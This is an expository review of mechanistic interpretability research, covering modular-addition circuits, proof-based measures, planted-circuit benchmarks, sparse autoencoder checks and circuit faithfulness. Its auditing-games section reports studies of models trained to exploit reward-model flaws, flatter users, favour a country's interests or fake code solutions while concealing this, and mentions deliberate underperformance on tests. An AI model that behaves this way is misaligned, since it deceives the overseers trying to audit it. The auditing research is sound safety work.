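Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole network when the network performs modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves 1. The requirement is exact and the possible inputs are few enough to check every one, so analysts can compare an explanation with everything the network does, which they cannot do for a runway detector.

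### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It had four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen.

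They then worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. For a frequency *k*, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. The number a has the angle wa, which the network represents by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum:

 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

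3. It gives every candidate answer c a score:

 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Both correspond to a whole number of turns around the circle, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because going past 113 starts another turn.

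This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 50 + 70 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7. If every frequency counts equally, four of the 113 candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
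| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answers 15 and 23 score almost as well as the right answer, 7. Adding the other frequencies separates them, because the waves all peak together only at 7.

### What the ablations showed

The network produces about 1.4 million scores across all pairs. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in them. Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 neurons fairly closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

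The researchers then removed parts of the computation. The explanation relies on ten patterns in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns | 5.27 |
| For comparison: give every answer the same probability | 4.73 |

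Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. This is much stronger evidence than a single ablation because it tests whether the described parts are both necessary and sufficient. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

The improvement in the second and third rows supports the claim that the five frequencies do the useful computation, but it also means that the description performs better than the network. The network contains something else that slightly worsens its performance. An assessor would want that recorded too, because it is part of what will be running. The researchers could establish that it is harmless here by running every pair.

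Saved copies of the network also showed how the circuit formed. The network memorised answers for about 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the circuit until about pass 9,400, and lost the memorised answers over the next few thousand passes. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure that shrinks weights, and the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never learned to handle new pairs.

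### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the "clock" and asked whether other networks use it. The clock's second step multiplies cosines and sines, which attention heads can do. The researchers trained a similar network, for addition modulo 59, with its attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. It reached perfect accuracy by a different method.

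This method, the "pizza", averages the two positions instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 0 + 1, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 all give 1. The midpoints of these three pairs lie on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore has to find only which line the midpoint is on, as if finding the right slice of a pizza. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

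The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On the clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. With a single circle, the network got 33% of the pairs right and failed at particular differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. With all three, it got 91% right. The circles compensate for each other's failures because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

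Both algorithms can reach perfect accuracy, so a test score does not distinguish them. But an assessor could use the pizza formula to find the inputs with the smallest margin for error and test those.

The explanations covered only some of the networks. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer passed the researchers' test for circular representations, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have come close to passing. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those networks for later.

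### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked this step only by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained it for pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

Each neuron has its own angle φ, and the weights leading out of it use twice that angle. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron adds this to the score of candidate c:

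max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the algorithm needs. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' total differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%.

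This is a complete account of what the neurons do, but its trace links are odd because the meaningful unit is a whole group of neurons. With four frequencies and 512 neurons, each neuron is one of roughly 130 similar rectangles. A reviewer who asks what neuron 212 is for can learn only that it fills a small gap between its neighbours.

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted their network's final scores better than the pizza formula, which the network should have followed. The clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation, against 86% for the pizza formula. The cause was something earlier descriptions had ignored: most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This response helps the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method is weakest.

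For most neurons, the main frequency explains more than 96% of the variation in the input. A record that described only this frequency would look almost complete, but it would omit the mechanism that protects the network in its most difficult cases. The percentage of variation explained is therefore a poor guide to whether the remainder matters for safety.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. In those 100 networks, the rectangles approximated the exact area to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

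### Attempts at one description

Two later papers argue that these networks differ less than they seem to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder rules out most candidates, and the only number that fits both is 10.

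A neuron with one frequency is active for a band of candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle. Bands at different frequencies overlap at the right answer and rarely anywhere else, so a handful of frequencies is enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this growth in experiments with networks of several designs.

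In the second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined all the neurons of one frequency as a group. Networks with ordinary attention looked nearly the same as those with fixed attention. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published showed the filled disc of midpoints typical of a pizza. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

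The sample is much larger than in the earlier studies, and re-examining the original network is a fair test. But the main comparison concerns the inputs to the first layer of neurons, and the supporting theorem assumes that each neuron follows a simple formula. The two papers also share several authors, so they are not independent confirmations. The disagreement may partly be about how much detail a description needs before two algorithms count as different.

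Most of the 2023 description has survived: the circles, the small set of frequencies and the cosine scores. The account of how the same weights combine the two numbers has changed, so anyone who had relied on the 2023 version in a safety case would have had to revise the case. Comparative studies address the separate problem of whether one network can have several equally good explanations.

Analysts can also miss a structure by looking for it with the wrong mathematics. Small networks also learn modular multiplication, but their weights appeared to use every frequency at once, which researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the apparent disorder came from the method of analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance,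 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves 5. When analysts arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and they can see that the network is adding exponents.

The researchers could find this because mathematicians had understood multiplication modulo a prime for centuries, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what runways look like.

### Why these frequencies?

Addition modulo 113 gives no reason for a network to use frequency 14 rather than 15. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the choice of frequency to the random starting weights. They trained networks of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies, which grow at different speeds. The one that grows fast enough to dominate the neuron is usually one that starts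 out strong and whose angles in the incoming and outgoing weights already nearly match.

In a reconstructed design rationale, analysts can therefore state what a frequency contributes, but they can attribute the network's use of 14 in particular only to chance. They can also name alternatives, since many other sets of frequencies would have worked. This is more than they can usually say about a trained network.

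He and colleagues also derived the scores of an idealised network exactly, which predicts its second choices as well as its answers. For 5 + 9, the right answer, 14, gets the highest score, but 10 and 18, which are twice 5 and twice 9, get almost half as much. All other candidates score below zero.

Some of the "why" questions remain open. The proofs of He and colleagues mainly concern neurons that square their input and start with small weights. Their networks also end up using all 11 frequencies, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that networks switch from using all frequencies to using a few when they are given another layer or allowed to learn their own representation of the numbers. They say they don't know why, and they have no useful estimate of how many neurons each frequency needs.

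A more basic open question is why training produces waves, the network's most obvious feature. Researchers were still working on this three years after the network was called fully reverse engineered. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the theory of He and colleagues presupposes the connection between waves and modular addition, because it describes the weights as sums of waves from the beginning. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

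### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Percentages of explained variation can mislead, so some researchers use a stricter measure. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They judge the explanation by how much computation the proof takes and how close the bound comes to the true accuracy.

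Someone who understands nothing about a network can still prove its accuracy by running it on every input. The bound is exact, but the proof is as long as possible. It takes 12,769 runs for modular addition, and would take about 10⁴⁷ for a language model with a 50,000-word vocabulary and ten-word inputs. At the other extreme, it takes no work to prove that accuracy is at least 0%, but that bound is useless. An analyst who understands how the network works can find a proof between these extremes by treating many inputs together instead of checking each one.

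Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A proof might rely on the attention heads attending more to larger numbers. One can calculate from the network's weights the smallest advantage the largest number can have, and the most the rest of the network could subtract from it. Whenever the advantage is greater, the answer is certain to be right. The team wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds.

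The main obstacle was "structureless errors", the small differences between a network's weights and the tidy pattern in the explanation. In practice these differences mostly cancel. If 512 neurons each deviate by 0.01 in random directions, the deviations typically sum to about 0.2. But a short proof cannot cover every combination, so it has to use the worst case, in which all 512 deviations point in the harmful direction and sum to 5.1. In a network with several layers, each layer can magnify the worst case from the one before, so the bound soon becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

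Yip and colleagues had a similar problem with their rectangles. Their bound can be computed in time proportional to the number of neurons, but it limits the error of the middle layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the curve can differ from each rectangle's height only by a limited amount within that rectangle. Adding up these limits gives a bound that holds for every input.

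| Frequency | Actual error, from running every input | Error bound from the short proof |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation contains some information. But the proved bounds are at least ten times the actual values. The errors partly cancel where rectangles that are too dense lie next to rectangles that are too sparse, and Yip and colleagues knew no quick way to calculate by how much. They concluded that they did not completely understand the numerical integration.

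This measure is attractive for safety cases because gaps in the analysts' explanation show up as a longer proof or a looser bound. So far, however, even one of the best-understood layers in the field yields only loose guarantees.

### Circuits with guarantees over a region of inputs

Another approach gives up on explaining the computation and proves only that a circuit is sufficient. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing everything outside it and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs, which leaves open what happens between the samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require agreement for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. For every such input z,

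distance between circuit(z) and network(z) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verification program, similar in purpose to the solver that Gopinath and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. A second version of the guarantee lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could reach within the region, instead of one fixed value.

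To find a small circuit, a search program starts from the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still holds. Hadad and colleagues show with a toy example that "smallest" has several meanings. In it, six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six outputs with ⊕ gives x₂.

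The first three components form a circuit that also gives x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel, as B and C did in the runway example. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so each appears essential. But removing both copies of x₁ at once leaves the first component, which is enough on its own. A search that starts from all six components and removes one at a time stops at five, because it can drop only the sixth, which always gives 0. Finding the true minimum takes much more computation.

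In experiments on standard image-recognition networks, the method produced much more robust circuits than sampling did. Hadad and colleagues report that even tiny changes to the input could break the sampled circuits. For an assessor, this is an improvement in faithfulness, but it has two limits. The regions surround particular images, so, like the images themselves, they do not cover "runways at dusk". The guarantee also shows only that a set of components reproduces the output, not what those components do, so someone still has to write the entry that a trace link would point to.

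### Networks trained to be easier to read

Developers can change what they train instead of improving the analysis. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design, along with methods that limit the number of active features or attention links.

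The team then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the resulting circuit detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its kind. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. Each part has a short description that a reviewer could check. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

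At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights are easier to read but predict text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. A circuit for quotation marks is also far from a safety function.

Still, a developer who trains a sparse network has made a design decision before training, with a recorded reason, to help later reviewers, as Feakins and colleagues want. The method is harder to apply to a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an existing dense one in order to explain the dense one. Analysts then have to show that what they find in the sparse model also holds for the original.

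## Controlled tests: recovering structure that was put there on purpose

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so nobody can mark a proposed one right or wrong. Barez and colleagues report that recent work urges the field to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. One way to do so is to test interpretability methods on systems that researchers already understand, either because engineers designed them or because researchers planted a particular structure in them.

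### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Like analysts of a neural network, Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram and could record or disable any part.

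They also knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and an adder. None of their methods recovered this description.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one of three games. | They belong to simple parts such as adders. No transistor is specific to a game. |
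| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors track brightness closely. | The five examples in the paper have no direct role in setting brightness. |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game the accumulator does not affect the registers. | The accumulator does affect the registers. |
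| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing. | Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip processes an instruction. |

Disabling transistors is a form of ablation. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference to any game when disabled, and 1,560 stopped all three. An analyst who labelled one of the rest "the Donkey Kong transistor" would be misstating its intended purpose, even though the experiment behind the label was repeatable.

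The study is less damaging to circuit analysis than it may seem. Jonas and Kording observed only the start of each game, which uses many parts of the chip at once, and they acknowledge that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers usually choose inputs that isolate one task. Jonas and Kording also suggest that someone who understood binary numbers could look for an adder. Similarly, researchers could not explain the small networks that multiply until they looked for the right mathematics.

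### Networks built from a known program

Researchers can also build a neural network from a known design. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "xacx", it marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons does the marking and an attention head does the averaging, so researchers know the correct description of each part in advance.

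These networks are much tidier than trained ones because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own place. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard a test on them as a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to store their variables in less space. A compressed network for sorting numbers remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Although the training penalised differences from the original layers, the compressed network apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the original used a separate slot for each possible position. The program therefore no longer reliably described how the network worked. Developers who hope to give a network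 a design rationale by starting from a written program would have to check that training had not changed the design.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train a network to follow a program:

1. They assign each step of the program to a component of the network.
2. They run the network on one input, but replace a component's activity with its activity on another input. The training penalises the network unless its output matches what the program would give after the same swap.
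3. They make similar swaps in components that have no assigned step, and penalise any change in the answer.

The third step is their addition to an existing method. Without it, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 could pass the second test while unassigned components did part of the calculation. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

The researchers used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. One of the best, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that matter little. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and a method that learns which components it can switch off. On these networks, where the correct circuits are known, ACDC clearly did better.

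But how they plant the circuit can affect the result. Two of the weaker methods rely on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. They also found that setting components outside the circuit to zero affected the output, so the planted circuits may not account for everything these networks do.

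The record must identify the right components and also describe what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a successor to *InterpBench*, tests the second step. It gives an AI agent one of 84 known circuits and requires it to work out the role of each component, with 163 annotated components as the answer key.

### Scores on known and natural circuits

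*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested circuit-finding methods on one network with a planted circuit and on several ordinary language models. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary".

For the planted circuit, the score below is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuit in the ordinary models, so the score instead measures how far the proposed circuits' behaviour is from the whole model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes, and 0 is best.

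| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swap the activity on each connection and measure the exact effect | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate that effect from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimate it from gradients in several small steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Compare what one part sends with what the next receives, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

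The stepwise gradient method did well everywhere, which is some evidence that success on a planted circuit carries over. The results for the other methods give less support for this. The exact method did worse than chance on the planted circuit but had the best score on GPT-2. Comparing signals without intervening did fairly well on the planted circuit but barely beat random choice on Qwen.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method did worse because they ran it on fewer examples, since it was slow, and because it tests each connection alone. Effects measured one at a time can mislead when parts cancel or replace each other, as B and C did in the runway example. The scores also measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, so the 0.02 on GPT-2 does not show that the exact method found the true circuit there.

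The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can locate a hypothesized variable. When adding 17 and 25, a model might store the 1 that people carry to the tens column. If researchers replace this variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The strongest method produced the predicted answer at most 65% of the time in Llama 3.1, and results for Gemma 2 were at chance. Unlike with a planted network, researchers don't know whether these models lack the variable or store it in a form that the methods cannot find.

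### Plausible features from random numbers

*MIB* also tested sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + z₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's pattern, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input. On these tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that the features were no better than the model's ordinary neurons for locating variables. When the variable was the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice science questions, swaps in Llama 3.1 gave the predicted result, averaged over layers, 69% of the time with neurons and 55% with autoencoder features.

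In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, with about 20 active at a time. To imitate the uneven frequencies in real models, they made some features active in 6% of samples and others in only about three in a million. They gave each autoencoder room for exactly 3,200 features and set it to use the correct number at a time.

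All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activity. One type recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally frequent, the best type recovered 99.9%, while another recovered three features out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variation. Explaining a high percentage of the variation is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. The bias towards common features is particularly bad for safety work, because the feature an assessor most needs to find may be active only in rare conditions.

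Researchers have no list of a real model's true features, but they can compare an autoencoder trained on that model with one that should find nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which words would activate the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

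The descriptions could still be true. A random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so a feature can respond reliably to "Tuesday" even if the network has learned nothing. "Responds to Tuesday" is then true of the feature, but the feature serves no purpose because the network cannot do anything useful. An entry in a design record also needs evidence that the network uses the feature.

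Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguishes autoencoder features in trained models from those in random models. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, while in random models they remain tied to one or a few. The usual average score does not capture this difference.

In a different control, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, or let it move only a limited distance from those values.

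| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because it involves intervening on the model, though even a successful edit does not establish that the dictionary reflects how the model divides up its computation. A "partly random" dictionary can still learn a lot. In one version, each pattern had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to any pattern unrelated to that starting point. That is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random patterns have a similarity close to zero.

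The dictionaries also vary with the autoencoder's own random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one case in which only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

### Auditing games

Other researchers plant a behaviour instead of a mechanism and ask people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

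Three of the four teams discovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. These three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. Access clearly mattered, but the game does not show how much the weights alone contributed, because the successful teams also had documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit.

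A game with human teams works only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

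The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write many varied openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued. This tool and the next two best used only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals.

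Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models. When the behaviour had been planted using documents, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models with weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost four percentage points in models where that training was stronger. One tool, which pushes the model's activity towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3% overall, partly because the models then confessed to faults they did not have.

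The agent was responsible for some of these failures. In a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, features about AI regulation helped it discover a bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With tools that only questioned the model, it found the bias in 15 of 16. A better investigator might make better use of the internal evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

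The other games they summarise also give mixed evidence. In one from 2025, questioning models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another 2025 study, an agent that compared a model's activity before and after extra training identified the subject of that training significantly better than agents that only asked questions. An assessor could use this comparison only if the developer had kept the earlier version of the model.

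*AuditBench* suggests that skilled questioning is often more reliable than current internal tools at finding functions that nobody asked for. This only partly helps to reconstruct a design record, because an auditor who discovers a bias by questioning still cannot link it to any part of the network, or show that removing that part would remove the bias. The scoring also doesn't penalize an auditor who makes ten guesses and gets nine wrong, but an assessor would have to investigate all ten. False alarms will matter more as developers begin to use such audits before release.

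### From planted structure to trained structure

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results for the largest models. This presumption is reasonable, but the unusually small gradients show that a method can also fail because of how researchers planted the circuit.

Success on these tests is harder to generalize to ordinary language models. The *InterpBench* networks were trained with the same kind of swap that several circuit-finding methods use, which probably makes their circuits easier to find. Each network also performs only one task, far fewer than a language model. The *AuditBench* behaviours came from short, narrow training of a finished model, which tends to change a small, readable part of its activity. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

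Software engineers have a similar problem with a technique called error seeding. They insert known errors into a program, see what share of them the testers find, and use it to estimate how many real errors exist:

estimated total = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as easy to find as the real ones. Suppose auditors find ten unwanted functions in a language model. On the easiest group of *AuditBench* models, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3%, which would imply about 19 functions in total, with nine still hidden. On the hardest group it was 22.2%, which would imply about 45, with 35 still hidden.

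The same agent and tools produced both rates. The two groups of models differed in how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how they had trained the models not to confess it. An assessor could ask for behaviours to be planted and concealed in several ways in copies of the actual network, and use the lowest rate. But functions that arose in ordinary training may be harder to find than any of the planted behaviours.

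## Comparative studies: whether one network admits several reconstructions

Analysts of a trained network may disagree even about which parts produce a behaviour. Two engineers recovering requirements from the same old program can at least point to the same line, though they may disagree about what it is for. If several explanations of a network pass the same tests, an assessor has no reason to accept one over the others as the design record.

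### The Mary and John circuit

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together carry out three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "John".
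3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, they measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the other name. F is the average of this difference over many sentences, and it is 3.56 for the whole model M. To find F for the circuit C alone, they replaced the activity of every head outside C with that head's average activity on similar sentences that mention three different people. They then applied three criteria.

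**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the lead. This criterion compares only outputs.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful. But if researchers remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. For every set of heads K in the circuit, this gap should therefore be small:

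|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least once some others are gone. For each head v, there should be a set K that makes this difference large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the model's lead. Completeness was harder to achieve. When the researchers removed all the name movers from the model, its lead fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The gap was then small for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's lead.

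Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. An analyst who checked only faithfulness could have recorded either circuit.

### How the choice of ablation changes the result

The 87% figure also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. They ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, used activity from another sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

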